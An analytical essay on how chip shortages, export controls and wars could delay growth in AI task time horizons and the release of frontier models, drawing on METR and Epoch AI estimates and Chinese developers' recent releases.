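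The pause causes the longer delay for near targets, and the slowdown does for distant ones. The delays are equal when the target is AI that can do tasks of about 270 hours, or six and a half working weeks. Forecasters interested in the next model should therefore worry most about sudden interruptions, while those interested in AI that can do a year's work should worry more about lasting limits on chips, power or finance.

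If research keeps its share of total compute, the supply shocks worked out earlier delay horizons by as many months as they delay compute. If deliveries returned to their old trend line after a year with no new chips, the 12-month delay would shrink to less than four months a year later and to about six weeks a year after that. Diverting compute from research can also cause a long delay. The laboratory whose customers' needs grew fourfold would be almost seven months behind, even though its total supply grew on schedule.

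A lasting fall in compute growth from 2.5-fold to twofold a year, which is milder than a halving, would lengthen the doubling time from 3.6 months to about 4.8 and delay the one-month horizon by three months.

The rule is less reliable when a laboratory loses chips it already has. The laboratory would still have its finished models, so the best horizon would stay where it was until research compute recovered enough to produce better ones. Applied literally, the equation for $H$ would wrongly give a horizon that drops along with compute.

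These delays also depend on the starting point. If the 27-hour figure is off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, the largest error ErnestScribbler considered, the number of remaining doublings changes by 1.2. The delay from halved growth would then be anywhere from 5 to 14 months instead of 9.5. ErnestScribbler also found that accounting for failed human attempts raises horizons by 28% to 47%. Raising the 27-hour figure by a similar amount would shorten the delay by one to two months.

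Requiring higher reliability lengthens the delay. METR finds that 50% and 80% horizons follow very similar trends, so the same doubling time can be used for both. If today's 80% horizon is four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon of 27 hours, a month of work at 80% reliability is 4.6 to 5.2 doublings away, and halving compute growth would delay it by 17 to 19 months.

### How soon a slowdown takes effect

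The 19-month wait assumes that algorithmic progress slows as soon as growth in experimental compute does, but in the theory this adjustment takes time. Whitfill and colleagues leave it out because they expect half of it to happen within months, and only slightly more slowly when compute growth slows. But in their equation, the adjustment time is inversely proportional to the growth rate of experimental compute, so halving the growth rate doubles the adjustment time. With $\lambda = 1$, half of the adjustment takes about six months if experimental compute grows fourfold a year, and about a year if it grows twofold.

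That is long compared with a 9.5-month wait. If compute growth halved today, growth in training compute would slow at once, but algorithmic progress would slow only gradually. With $\lambda = 1$, the one-month horizon would take about 15 months to arrive. If algorithms kept improving at the old rate throughout, it would take about 13. The second figure depends mainly on how much of the growth in horizons comes from algorithms. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses a share of 46%, which also gives 13 months, and its range of 31% to 71% gives waits from 14 months down to 11. The rule therefore probably overstates the delay for a milestone this close. It does better for milestones several years away, because the adjustment is nearly complete by then.

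A pause in compute growth has a smaller effect at first, because researchers can keep improving algorithms by experimenting on the chips they have. When compute starts to grow again, algorithms take a while to return to their old rate of improvement, and the delay slowly approaches the full length of the pause.

In some theories, the pace of progress depends on the amount of research compute rather than its growth rate. One example is the theory in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a study of treaties that would restrain AI development, in which quadrupling the compute doubles the pace. If compute stopped growing, progress would continue at its present speed, whereas in the theory of Whitfill and colleagues it would gradually fade. If compute growth halved, the first year's progress would be about 17% lower than with unchanged growth, leaving aside any effect of better AI on research speed.

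In both theories, the amount of compute determines how quickly new ideas arrive, but the theories differ on what happens as AI improves. Whitfill and colleagues assume that ideas get harder to find, so a constant supply of compute produces less and less growth. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, research instead speeds up as systems become more capable, becoming ten times faster between the point when AI automates machine-learning engineering and the point when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Whether progress can continue if compute stops growing depends largely on which of these effects is stronger.

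A more immediate problem for the rule is that horizons are now growing almost twice as fast as it would predict from compute. If research compute grows fourfold a year, about as fast as OpenAI's total compute grew in 2024 and 2025, a factor of 0.89 gives a doubling time of 6.8 months. That matches the old trend, but Kinniment and colleagues now estimate 3.6 months.

Each unit of compute may now lengthen horizons more, perhaps because reinforcement learning uses it better. If so, halving compute growth would still halve horizon growth, and the wait for a one-month horizon would be 19 months. But if the extra speed comes from something that doesn't depend on compute growth, a slowdown would reduce only the rest of horizon growth. Horizon growth would fall from 3.3 doublings a year to about 2.4, and the wait would be 13 months.

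## Whether better methods can replace missing compute

The proportional model ties the growth of time horizons to the growth of compute, and progress since 2024 is the best evidence against it. Horizons grew about 3.3-fold a year when they doubled every seven months, and they grow tenfold a year at METR's current doubling time of 3.6 months. Compute did not speed up to match. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that training compute was growing about fourfold a year, and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) cites an estimate of 3.3-fold a year for the total stock of chips.

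Better methods could make up for missing compute, but they would have to improve very fast. Whitfill and colleagues found that ten times the effective compute makes horizons about 2.8 times as long. At that rate, tenfold growth in horizons takes about 160-fold growth in effective compute. If chips supply a factor of four, algorithms must supply a factor of 40. Cunningham and colleagues collected estimates of yearly algorithmic progress that range from 1.5-fold, for small-scale pre-training, to tenfold, for everything that goes into a model. So either methods have improved much faster than those estimates, or each unit of compute now lengthens horizons more than it used to.

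The acceleration also appears outside METR's tasks. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of ability and checked how well each curve predicted later results. On three measures, the best fit was one straight line for reasoning models and another for the rest. Reasoning models started with a jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that developers have not targeted in their recent reinforcement learning. But an acceleration would be hard to detect, because only about a year of WeirdML data predates reasoning models.

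### Reinforcement learning that started small

One explanation, which Epoch AI put forward in May 2025, is that reinforcement learning produced a large gain that can happen only once. It used so little compute at first that developers could multiply that amount many times over without buying more chips. OpenAI's o3 came out four months after o1 and used ten times as much training compute, a figure that almost certainly refers to reinforcement learning alone. DeepSeek spent about $1 million on reinforcement learning for R1, roughly 20% of what pre-training cost. R1's reinforcement learning took about $6 \times 10^{23}$ operations, while the largest training runs of the time took more than $10^{26}$.

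The compute used for reinforcement learning has to grow more slowly once it takes up a large part of all training compute. Suppose it starts at a hundredth of the total and grows tenfold every four months, while the total grows fourfold a year. It catches up in ten months, or in fifteen if it starts at a thousandth. After that, it can grow only as fast as the total. Epoch AI thought progress in reasoning models might then slow too, although it acknowledged that better data and algorithms might have caused most of the gains.

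On this explanation, horizons stay ahead of the old trend, but their lead stops growing. After two years of doubling every three and a half months, horizons are about ten times as long as they would be if they had doubled every seven months. That lead equals roughly two years of progress at the old rate.

The slowdown has not yet appeared in METR's trend. Epoch AI's figures implied that reinforcement learning would catch up by about 2026. Early that year, some forecasters expected the doubling time to return to seven months in 2026 or 2027, but in November METR still measured it at 3.6 months.

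A recent slowdown could take time to change a trend line, though, and two of METR's own estimates look more like the old pace. METR put Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours early in 2026. Doubling every 3.6 months would have raised that to 68 hours nine months later, but the best public model in November had a horizon of 27 hours, which implies a doubling time of nearly eight months. This is weak evidence, because METR used different tasks for the two measurements and the 2.5-fold gap between 68 and 27 hours is hardly larger than the error that ErnestScribbler considered possible in a single horizon.

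There is also some evidence from ordinary work. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites OpenAI's data on its internal tasks, where the time horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict. Four months is a short period, but the slower growth makes sense if reinforcement learning mostly helps with work that a computer can check.

### Faster progress at Anthropic

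The other explanation is that developers now find better methods faster, with no extra growth in compute. METR's assessment of Anthropic is the most direct evidence for this. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), on an index that combines many benchmarks. Earlier in 2026, Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* had suggested that the company's latest jump might be explained by an unusually large rise in training compute, which the company might not be able to repeat. METR saw the internal data and was confident that faster growth in compute was not the cause.

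METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. Rodriguez explains that a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration but could not explain why it lasted. METR considers its 80% estimate very uncertain, and outsiders cannot check it because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The index also covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make recent progress look faster. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi concedes that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump and no lasting change in pace.

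Even if the 80% is right, Anthropic might not be able to keep up this pace without more chips. METR ruled out a faster rise in training compute, but compute kept rising, and the AI agents that helped with the research also ran on chips. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says the present trend points to a system that can design its own successor "given enough compute".

According to Infobae, Anthropic is delegating a growing share of its AI development to AI systems, but its researchers still use the models mainly as assistants. METR saw some signs that fully autonomous work will soon play a larger role.

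It is not clear how much this help speeds up research. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's developers produced eight times as much code in the second quarter as they had before coding agents, but that the company thinks this "almost certainly" overstates the productivity gain. In a March survey of 130 employees, the median estimate was a fourfold gain. Kwa (2026), first author on METR's original time-horizon study, calculates that eight times as much code of the same quality implies that each researcher's total output more than doubled, though others at METR disagree.

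Anthropic's staff now struggle to review all the code Claude writes, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. This is an example of Amdahl's law, which limits how much a process speeds up when only one step gets faster. If writing code takes half of a project's time and becomes eight times as fast, the project goes only about 1.8 times as fast. In a chip shortage, experiments could become the slow step, and faster coding would then help very little.

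### Trading labour for compute

Researchers can make up for missing chips to some extent. Suppose a laboratory's chips can run 100 experiments a week, and ten of them lead to improvements. If it loses half the chips, it runs 50, and five succeed. Better researchers could restore the old pace by choosing experiments twice as well. But if the laboratory could run only five experiments, even perfect choices would give at most five improvements. Researchers could also run more experiments on the same chips by making each one smaller, as long as the results still hold for large models.

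Economists often describe this trade-off with the formula

$$Y = \left[\alpha K^{\rho} + (1-\alpha)L^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}$$

Here $Y$ is the pace of algorithmic progress, $K$ is compute, $L$ is research labour and $\alpha$ is the weight on compute. $\rho$ measures how easily labour replaces compute. When $\rho$ is close to zero, more labour can always compensate for lost compute. When it is well below zero, each further loss of compute takes much more labour to replace, and past some point no amount is enough. The table shows the increase in labour that would keep the pace unchanged if the two inputs had equal weight.

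| Compute left | $\rho$ close to 0 | $\rho = -0.2$ | $\rho = -0.4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 2 times | 2.2 times | 2.6 times |
| A quarter | 4 times | 6.9 times | 29 times |
| A tenth | 10 times | 81 times | No amount is enough |

A laboratory that loses half its compute needs two to three times as much labour, whichever value is right. The disagreement over the value matters for deeper cuts in compute, and for whether AI systems could keep improving themselves for years on a fixed stock of chips.

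Epoch AI used a substitution parameter of −0.4, taken from an estimate for American manufacturing, to model how well labour can replace compute. It concluded that AI self-improvement would fizzle out before algorithms became ten times as efficient. With that value, even unlimited labour could make progress only about six times as fast as today if compute stayed fixed. Tom Davidson argues in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that manufacturing is a poor guide to AI research. Manufacturing data typically cover changes of about twofold in the ratio of workers to machines, while AI could multiply research labour many thousands of times. The data also show the effect of adding workers, not of having workers who think faster or better.

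Davidson's other main point is that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. A sceptic could reply that the useful experiments are those close in size to the largest training runs, which still need a lot of compute. Davidson answers that training runs have grown faster than the world's compute for ten years, so the world can run fewer such experiments than before, yet algorithms have kept improving. This weakens the case that progress needs large experiments. But total research compute grew enormously over those years, so they provide little evidence about what happens when it stops growing.

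Davidson thinks $\rho$ is probably between −0.2 and 0. From this he estimates a 10–40% chance that AI research will raise effective training compute 100,000-fold in under a year with no new hardware.

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, get a less optimistic result from laboratories' spending. They estimate that laboratories spend about two-thirds of their research money on compute and a third on researchers, and they use these shares to measure how much each contributes. They compare the growth of algorithmic efficiency in language models generally with the growth of both inputs at OpenAI and find returns of about 0.95, so doubling both inputs eventually almost doubles efficiency. If only labour grows, the returns fall to a third of that, about 0.32.

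Doubling the number of AI researchers would then raise efficiency by about 25%. That might let the laboratory run 25% more AI researchers on the same chips, but this would raise efficiency by only about another 7%, and further gains would soon fade. Ho and Whitfill stress that their data are poor, partly because they leave out outside researchers whose ideas laboratories also use. They suggest randomly assigning researchers different compute budgets and measuring how much each group discovers.

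In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Whitfill and Wu used data from four laboratories to make a more detailed estimate of whether labour can replace compute, but their two versions of the calculation gave conflicting answers.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate how much AI would have to help AI research for progress to speed up without more compute or people. Each one-point rise on an index of AI capabilities would have to make research at least 15% more productive. They put the current figure at around 9% and growing. They also describe a temporary speedup if AI improves only some parts of the process. If two parts of a training run use equal resources and AI nearly eliminates the resources needed for one, the run becomes only about twice as efficient, and further progress depends on the other part. In a July note for METR (2026), two of these nine economists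 wrote that they did not find the evidence for any particular bottleneck overwhelming and could not rule out a long, rapid acceleration.

A 2026 METR experiment tested whether AI agents could improve a training method at a reasonable cost. It used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that volunteers had already cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR estimated, very roughly, that each further 1% reduction cost about $2,500 in human labor.

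METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to spend on their own running costs and on experiments. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made no real progress, GPT-5.5 gained about 1%, and Opus 4.8 gained about 1.5%. At the human rate of progress per dollar, $10,000 would yield about 4%. Newer models may do better. METR did not vary compute and labour separately, so the experiment doesn't measure how well one can replace the other.

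### The length of the delay

Suppose a laboratory has only half its expected research compute for a year and then gets the rest. If algorithms improve in proportion to $Y$ and the same people work on them, progress runs at about 70% of its normal pace at all three values of $\rho$ in the table, so the laboratory loses about three and a half months of algorithmic progress. If compute's weight is two-thirds, as Ho and Whitfill estimate, it loses about four and a half months.

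Automated research could make the loss worse. If the researchers are all AI systems that run on the same chips, the shortage halves the labour as well as the compute. The pace of algorithmic progress then halves whatever the value of $\rho$, and the laboratory loses six months of it. To avoid any loss, the AI researchers would have to be four to five times as productive as they would otherwise have been. Once the chips came back, training compute would return to its trend, so horizons would be delayed by less than algorithms. In the proportional model, algorithms account for about half of the growth in horizons, so a six-month loss would delay horizons by about three months.

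If the slowdown lasts, the delay depends much more on what caused the acceleration after 2024. The next table shows how many months it would take to reach a one-month horizon if compute growth halved now.

| Cause of the faster progress | Wait without a slowdown | Wait with a slowdown | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| A one-time gain from reinforcement learning, now over | 18 | 37 | 18 |
| Each unit of compute now lengthens horizons more | 9.5 | 19 | 9.5 |
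| Better methods that don't depend on compute growth | 9.5 | 13 | 3.5 |
| AI research that sustains itself on a fixed stock of chips | 9.5 or less | 9.5 or less | Little or none |

METR's November doubling time is evidence that the gain has not yet run out, at least for tasks a computer can check. To sustain itself, research would need stronger feedback than Cunningham and colleagues find today. The most plausible delay for tasks a computer can check is therefore 3.5 to 9.5 months. The upper end looks more likely if AI agents cause most of the speed-up, because agents need chips too.

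## From a slower training run to a later release

A shortage that delays time horizons by some months may not delay releases by the same amount. A model's release date depends on how long the training run takes, what the lab decides to train, and how long it holds back the finished model.

### How long a run takes

A run lasts for as long as the chips need to do the required operations:

$$T = \frac{C}{N \times s}$$

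A training run takes $C/(Ns)$ seconds, where $C$ is the number of operations, $N$ is the number of chips, and $s$ is the number of operations each chip sustains per second. Epoch AI puts the largest known run, for xAI's Grok 4, at about $5 \times 10^{26}$ operations, though newer models whose developers publish no figures have probably used more. A laboratory with 100,000 chips that each sustain $4 \times 10^{14}$ operations per second would need 12.5 million seconds, or about 145 days, for a run the size of Grok 4's. With half the chips, it would need about 290 days.

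Chips in a large run work well below their peak speed because they spend much of the time waiting for data from memory or other chips. Epoch AI's *Estimation* gives 30% to 50% of peak as typical. The example assumes 40% of an H100's peak, the same share that *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) uses. The run would take 193 days at 30% and 116 days at 50%. Engineers could make up for losing a fifth of the chips by raising the share from 40% to 50%.

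When some of a run's chips arrive late, the run can be delayed by less time than the chips were. Epoch AI believes developers can, with some engineering effort, add new chips to a run that is already under way. If the laboratory starts with 50,000 chips and gets the other 50,000 after 100 days, the run takes 195 days, 50 more than planned.

A laboratory can also accept a longer run. Since 2020 the training time of leading language models has grown about 1.4-fold a year, and longer runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. But past a certain length, a run is no longer worth extending. Epoch AI's *The Longest Training Run* treats this as a choice of starting date. Suppose a model must be ready by date $D$. A laboratory that starts early trains for longer, while one that starts late has better algorithms and gets more compute for its money. If these improvements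 make a day of training more valuable at a steady rate $g$, a run that starts at time $s_0$ is worth

$$e^{g s_0}(D - s_0)$$

which is greatest when the run lasts $1/g$. With algorithms improving threefold a year and hardware per dollar 1.35-fold, $g$ is about 1.4 a year and the best length is 8.6 months. That matches Epoch AI's own estimate, which has a range of about 6 to 14 months. On current trends, it expects leading models to reach the limit around May 2027.

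By this standard, the 290-day run is slightly too long. But if a shortage stopped hardware from improving while algorithms kept improving threefold a year, the best length would rise to almost 11 months, because the laboratory would gain less by waiting. Faster progress in algorithms shortens the best length. At tenfold a year, the top of the range that Cunningham and colleagues collected, it falls to 4.6 months. A laboratory that spent 290 days on one run would then finish with outdated methods, and would do better to train a smaller model.

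The largest laboratories can also keep a training run on schedule by cutting experiments. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and customers in 2025. With 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of that year, it had perhaps 850,000 for research, and a run on 100,000 chips would have used about an eighth of them. OpenAI could therefore have lost half its research chips and still had enough for the run. A laboratory with only 100,000 research chips would have had to stop all its experiments to do the same run. This spare capacity doesn't last, however, because training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year.

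### Training a smaller model

OpenAI chose a smaller training run in 2025 even though its chip supply was growing. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 was probably the first GPT model trained with less compute than its immediate predecessor.

Before reasoning models appeared in autumn 2024, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. New reinforcement learning methods made tripling post-training at least as useful as tripling pre-training. In a round-number example from Epoch AI, if GPT-4.5 cost $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train, the new methods could reach the same overall performance with $20 million of pre-training and the same post-training. This would cut the total from $202 million to $22 million. The tenfold cut in pre-training is a rough estimate from limited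 data, and it varies with the benchmark.

Epoch AI argues that applying the new methods to GPT-4.5 itself would have taken OpenAI too much time or too many chips, because experiments on a large model are slower and need more computing power. Reinforcement learning at that scale would also have needed more high-quality training problems than OpenAI had. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were better at coding, and customers had been expecting a GPT-5 since 2023. OpenAI therefore pushed post-training as far as it could on a smaller model, and released it as GPT-5 in August 2025.

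OpenAI saved compute only on GPT-5's final training run. Epoch AI estimates that the company's spending on research compute, including experiments, rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. OpenAI was short of time and compute for experiments, so GPT-5 is better evidence of how laboratories avoid waiting than of how they cope when their compute supply falls.

A laboratory short of chips today could expect a smaller saving, because reinforcement learning probably now takes more than a tiny share of training compute. For that reason, Epoch AI forecast that GPT-6 would need a larger training run than GPT-4.5.

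Cutting experiments to protect the final run is also risky. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, who wants to be sure the algorithms are right before committing to a long and expensive run. xAI pre-trained Grok 4 on more data than anyone had used before, yet reviewers didn't find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Some people suspect it lacked algorithmic improvements that xAI's rivals had made.

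### Holding a model back

A developer with enough chips to train a model may still have too few to serve it. In autumn 2024 users asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, why its next models were taking so long. He said the models had become complex and the company faced "hard decisions" about where to use its compute, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI CEO*. In mid-2025 DeepSeek delayed its next model because it feared slow service, according to a report by The Information cited in Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them*. The Beijing company Moonshot AI had just released Kimi K2, and admitted within days that the model was running very slowly.

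In July 2026, Moonshot instead released its next flagship, Kimi K3, on schedule, then stopped accepting new subscribers a few days later. The Korea Times' *Kimi K3 developer suspends new subscriptions amid compute constraints* (2026) reports that demand had come close to the company's capacity within 48 hours. Existing subscribers kept their access, and Moonshot promised to admit others in batches. A forecaster who recorded only the release date would have missed the delay for new customers.

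Chinese developers can reduce this problem by publishing a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, so that anyone with suitable hardware can run it. American hosting companies can then serve the model on Nvidia chips that the developer can't buy. Mint cites the chip shortage as one reason Chinese developers publish weights so often. Publishing weights helps less with very large models. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, the nonprofit Mozilla lists 64 or more AI chips as the recommended hardware for serving K3.

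Even when a lab has enough compute, the time between finishing a model and releasing it varies a lot. OpenAI previewed o1 on 12 September 2024 and released the full version twelve weeks later, on 5 December. It announced o3 on 20 December and released it on 16 April 2025, a delay of almost four months, longer than one doubling of time horizons at the current rate. DeepSeek's V4-Pro dates from 24 April 2026, and the investor Tunguz expected V4 to stay in preview until mid-July. Kimi K3's weights came out within weeks of its announcement. Anthropic's strongest model of July 2026 was still private in November, with no public preview.

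Developers use the interval between training and release for further training, safety tests and finding enough chips. OpenAI's product chief, Kevin Weil, gave all three as reasons why the video generator Sora was still unreleased in autumn 2024. Finding chips would take longer in a shortage, but a laboratory could also shorten the other two tasks to hide a slow training run. If it usually holds a model for three months and the run finishes two months late, it can keep to its schedule by releasing after one month, with less testing.

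### Chinese developers and the November rule

A war over Taiwan has not happened, so the closest real test of a cut in chip supply is the effect of US export rules on Chinese developers. Since 2022, sellers have needed a US licence to ship H100s to China. Chinese companies could still rent such chips in data centres abroad, because the controls covered shipments but not remote use.

A rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), in effect since 19 November 2026, also restricts renting chips. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a data centre now needs a licence to give a company with a Chinese headquarters or parent access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", or roughly 750 H100s. Linked data centres count as one. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote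 Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that the rule also applies when someone else uses the chips to train a model for a Chinese company.

At that limit of 750 chips and the speed assumed earlier, the training-time formula gives about 53 years for a run the size of Grok 4's. The same chips could do the reinforcement learning for DeepSeek's R1, at $6 \times 10^{23}$ operations, in 23 days. An unlicensed cluster is therefore large enough for early-2025 reinforcement learning but far too small to pre-train a flagship model.

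A week after the rule took effect, Reuters reported on its consequences for two developers in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, carried by The Business Times. Nearly all of the report comes from anonymous sources, and it mixes events with expectations.

Z.AI, also called Zhipu, had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model of about 3 trillion parameters, in November, but had not done so by 26 November. On 23 November it instead released GLM-5.4, which it built on an existing model of 750 billion parameters. Z.AI says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models three to four times its size. Counting releases would not reveal the larger model's delay, because Z.AI still released a model in November as usual.

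Moonshot has not missed a release. It launched K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 that July. However, The Information reported that it abandoned a $150 million deal for Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre.

The longer delays are forecasts. One source said that the new rule could push GLM-5.5 into the first quarter of 2027 or later. Another said that Moonshot expects the gap between major releases to grow from six months to twelve or more if it loses all its overseas compute, because chips available in China could not make up the difference. The same person estimated that the next flagship, K4, could be delayed until around the middle of 2027. On Moonshot's usual schedule, it would appear in January.

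Moonshot's estimate is plausible if it loses a large share of its chips. Suppose training takes four of the usual six months, and the other two months of work don't depend on the number of chips. A twelve-month interval then leaves ten months for training, which matches the formula's result for a model of the planned size if Moonshot keeps 40% of its present compute. Moonshot could also train a smaller model and release it sooner.

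A complete loss of overseas compute is also the worst case. According to Lin, in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*, existing operators have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence, and BIS will consider applications one by one. Moonshot has also looked for chips in Europe, but the rule applies there too. Infobae's *El laboratorio chino Moonshot buscó alquilar en Europa chips de Nvidia* (2026) reports, citing CNBC, that the company discussed clusters of 8,000 or more processors, mainly to serve customers, and that one proposal would have required it to pay 30% to 50% more upfront than a non-Chinese client. None of CNBC's sources knew of a completed deal.

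### The rule and distillation

The rule can hardly explain why GLM-5.5 missed its November date, because it took effect that month and gave operators already renting out chips 90 days to comply. One of Reuters' sources attributed the delay partly to American companies getting better at preventing distillation.

Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's answers. It saves compute because the developer doesn't have to find good examples through many attempts of its own. Anthropic said in September that it had linked nearly 200 million exchanges with its Claude models to suspected distillation campaigns, which it attributed to Chinese developers including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI.

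There is disagreement about how much Chinese models have gained from distillation. Moonshot says K3's gains came from changes to its architecture, while Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office, said Moonshot had used Anthropic's Fable to develop the model. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026) notes that K3 came close to the leading models on popular benchmarks but was well behind in cybersecurity and mathematics, which might be a sign of distillation. This is weak evidence, since a developer that had concentrated on coding could produce the same pattern.

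Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Lin that safeguards against distillation matter sooner than the chip rule, because they affect post-training for intermediate releases, while the rule would have a major impact on pre-training for flagships. If he is right, a late update in the next few months would suggest that the safeguards caused the delay, and a late flagship in 2027 would suggest that the rule was at least partly responsible. The two effects also add to each other, because a developer that can no longer collect Claude's answers needs more compute to produce its own training data, while the rule reduces the compute it can rent.

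Developers also find partial substitutes. One of Reuters' sources said Moonshot has turned to distilling models from Google and Meta. Chinese chips are another option, though a limited one so far. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, the world's largest. Z.AI and DeepSeek have worked with Huawei to build systems on its chips, while Moonshot and Alibaba depend more on Nvidia chips abroad, according to the consultant Paul Triolo.

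Chinese policy has made the shortage worse. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers* says that the Trump administration allowed exports of Nvidia's H200, but that Beijing blocked them at the border to protect Chinese chipmakers. Any delay in 2027 will therefore reflect the combined effect of several policies.

### How far behind Chinese models are

Export rules do not seem to have delayed Chinese models by years, because recent ones have trailed American models by only a few months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each open-weight model's gap as the number of days between its release and that of the first public closed model to score as high on a common index. DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind in early 2025, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in July 2026. Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind when its weights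 came out on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December.

Amazon, an American company with unrestricted access to chips, did worse. Its open-weight model Ergo came out on 1 December, 175 days behind. Much of the lag must therefore come from something other than export rules, such as how hard a company tries to lead.

Other measures give larger gaps. Mozilla's analysis of METR's time horizons put open models about 4.4 months behind closed ones in September. *How far behind are open models?* found that, across 17 benchmarks, open models were 4 to 6 months behind on public tests but 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. Developers can prepare for a public test, so the private figure probably better reflects ordinary work. The gap was smallest around the time of R1. In *On Kimi K3*, thezvi put K3 at least four months behind, with a median guess of six. At METR's current doubling time, six months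 is more than one and a half doublings, so even a constant gap in months can mean a large difference in ability.

Sanctions on a single company seem to have had little immediate effect. In January 2025 the Commerce Department put Zhipu on its Entity List, a register of organisations that need a licence to receive US technology. Hindustan Times' *China’s Z.ai and America’s Self-Defeating AI Strategy* points out that Zhipu released the competitive GLM-4.5 about six months later, and takes this as proof that restrictions don't work. Six months is too short a test, because Zhipu lost access to new supplies but kept the chips it had, and a laboratory in that position falls behind gradually.

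DeepSeek's record fits somewhat better with the view that shortages cause delays. After R1 in January 2025 it released smaller updates, but its next major version, V4, did not appear until April 2026, about fifteen months later. *How far behind are open models?* discusses how V4 narrowed the gap less than expected. A shortage of chips for serving users reportedly caused the delay in mid-2025, but nobody has shown that it explains the whole fifteen months.

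The years since 2022 are a poor test of a full cut in chip supply, because Chinese developers could rent chips abroad and smuggle others in. Mint reported that $1 billion worth of banned chips entered China in a few months of 2025. The new rule makes renting much harder. Raschka's measure rises by one day for every day without a better open model. If no open model improves on K3.1 Pro before K4, and K4 arrives on 1 July 2027, it will have reached about ten months.

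## What a war does to the supply of chips

Some wars only raise the price of a chipmaker's supplies, and a profitable chipmaker can usually afford the increase. A war that stops the chip factories is much worse, because no amount of money can replace the missing chips until someone restarts the factories or builds new ones. The war in Iran has been the milder kind and has lasted long enough to show its effects. Forecasters have only estimates of the effects of a war over Taiwan.

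### The Iran war and the Strait of Hormuz

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, and most ships stopped using the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route out of the Persian Gulf. The strait had carried about a fifth of the world's liquefied natural gas, and gas prices in Europe and Asia rose by about 70%. Taiwan and South Korea, which make nearly all advanced AI processors and much of their memory, get 30–40% of their electricity from gas. In April, Epoch AI's *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (2026) predicted that chip production would probably hold even if the strait stayed closed for many more months.

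The main reason was that electricity is a small cost for a chipmaker. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, used 25,000 gigawatt-hours in 2024, about 8% of Taiwan's consumption. At the average industrial price of 11 cents per kilowatt-hour, that would have cost about $3 billion, or roughly 3% of its revenue. TSMC keeps more than half its revenue as operating profit, so it would still make money if electricity cost ten times as much and took about 30% of revenue. By comparison, the worst estimate Epoch AI cited was that a year-long closure would raise the price of European gas to nearly four times its pre-war level.

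Governments might have rationed power instead of letting the price rise, but Epoch AI expected Taiwan and South Korea to cut off other businesses before their chip factories. Taiwan also said that a major gas producer had promised to supply it.

Chipmakers use about 24% of the world's helium, mainly to cool silicon wafers and keep the air around them inert. The Gulf supplies about a third of the world's helium. If that supply stopped entirely and chipmakers kept their full share, everyone else, including hospitals with MRI scanners, would have about 43% less. Chipmakers could probably outbid these other users. Epoch AI was less confident about helium than about electricity, and South Korea claimed to have enough in reserve only until June.

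Data centres need far more electricity than chip factories do, but finished ones are unlikely to close. Powering an H100 costs about $1,000 a year in the United States, while renting it out brings in more than $15,000. Planned sites in Europe and Asia were at greater risk, because an extra 10–20% on total costs might be enough to stop some of them. The gas shock posed little risk to American sites, because US export terminals were already full and foreign buyers couldn't bid up the price of American gas.

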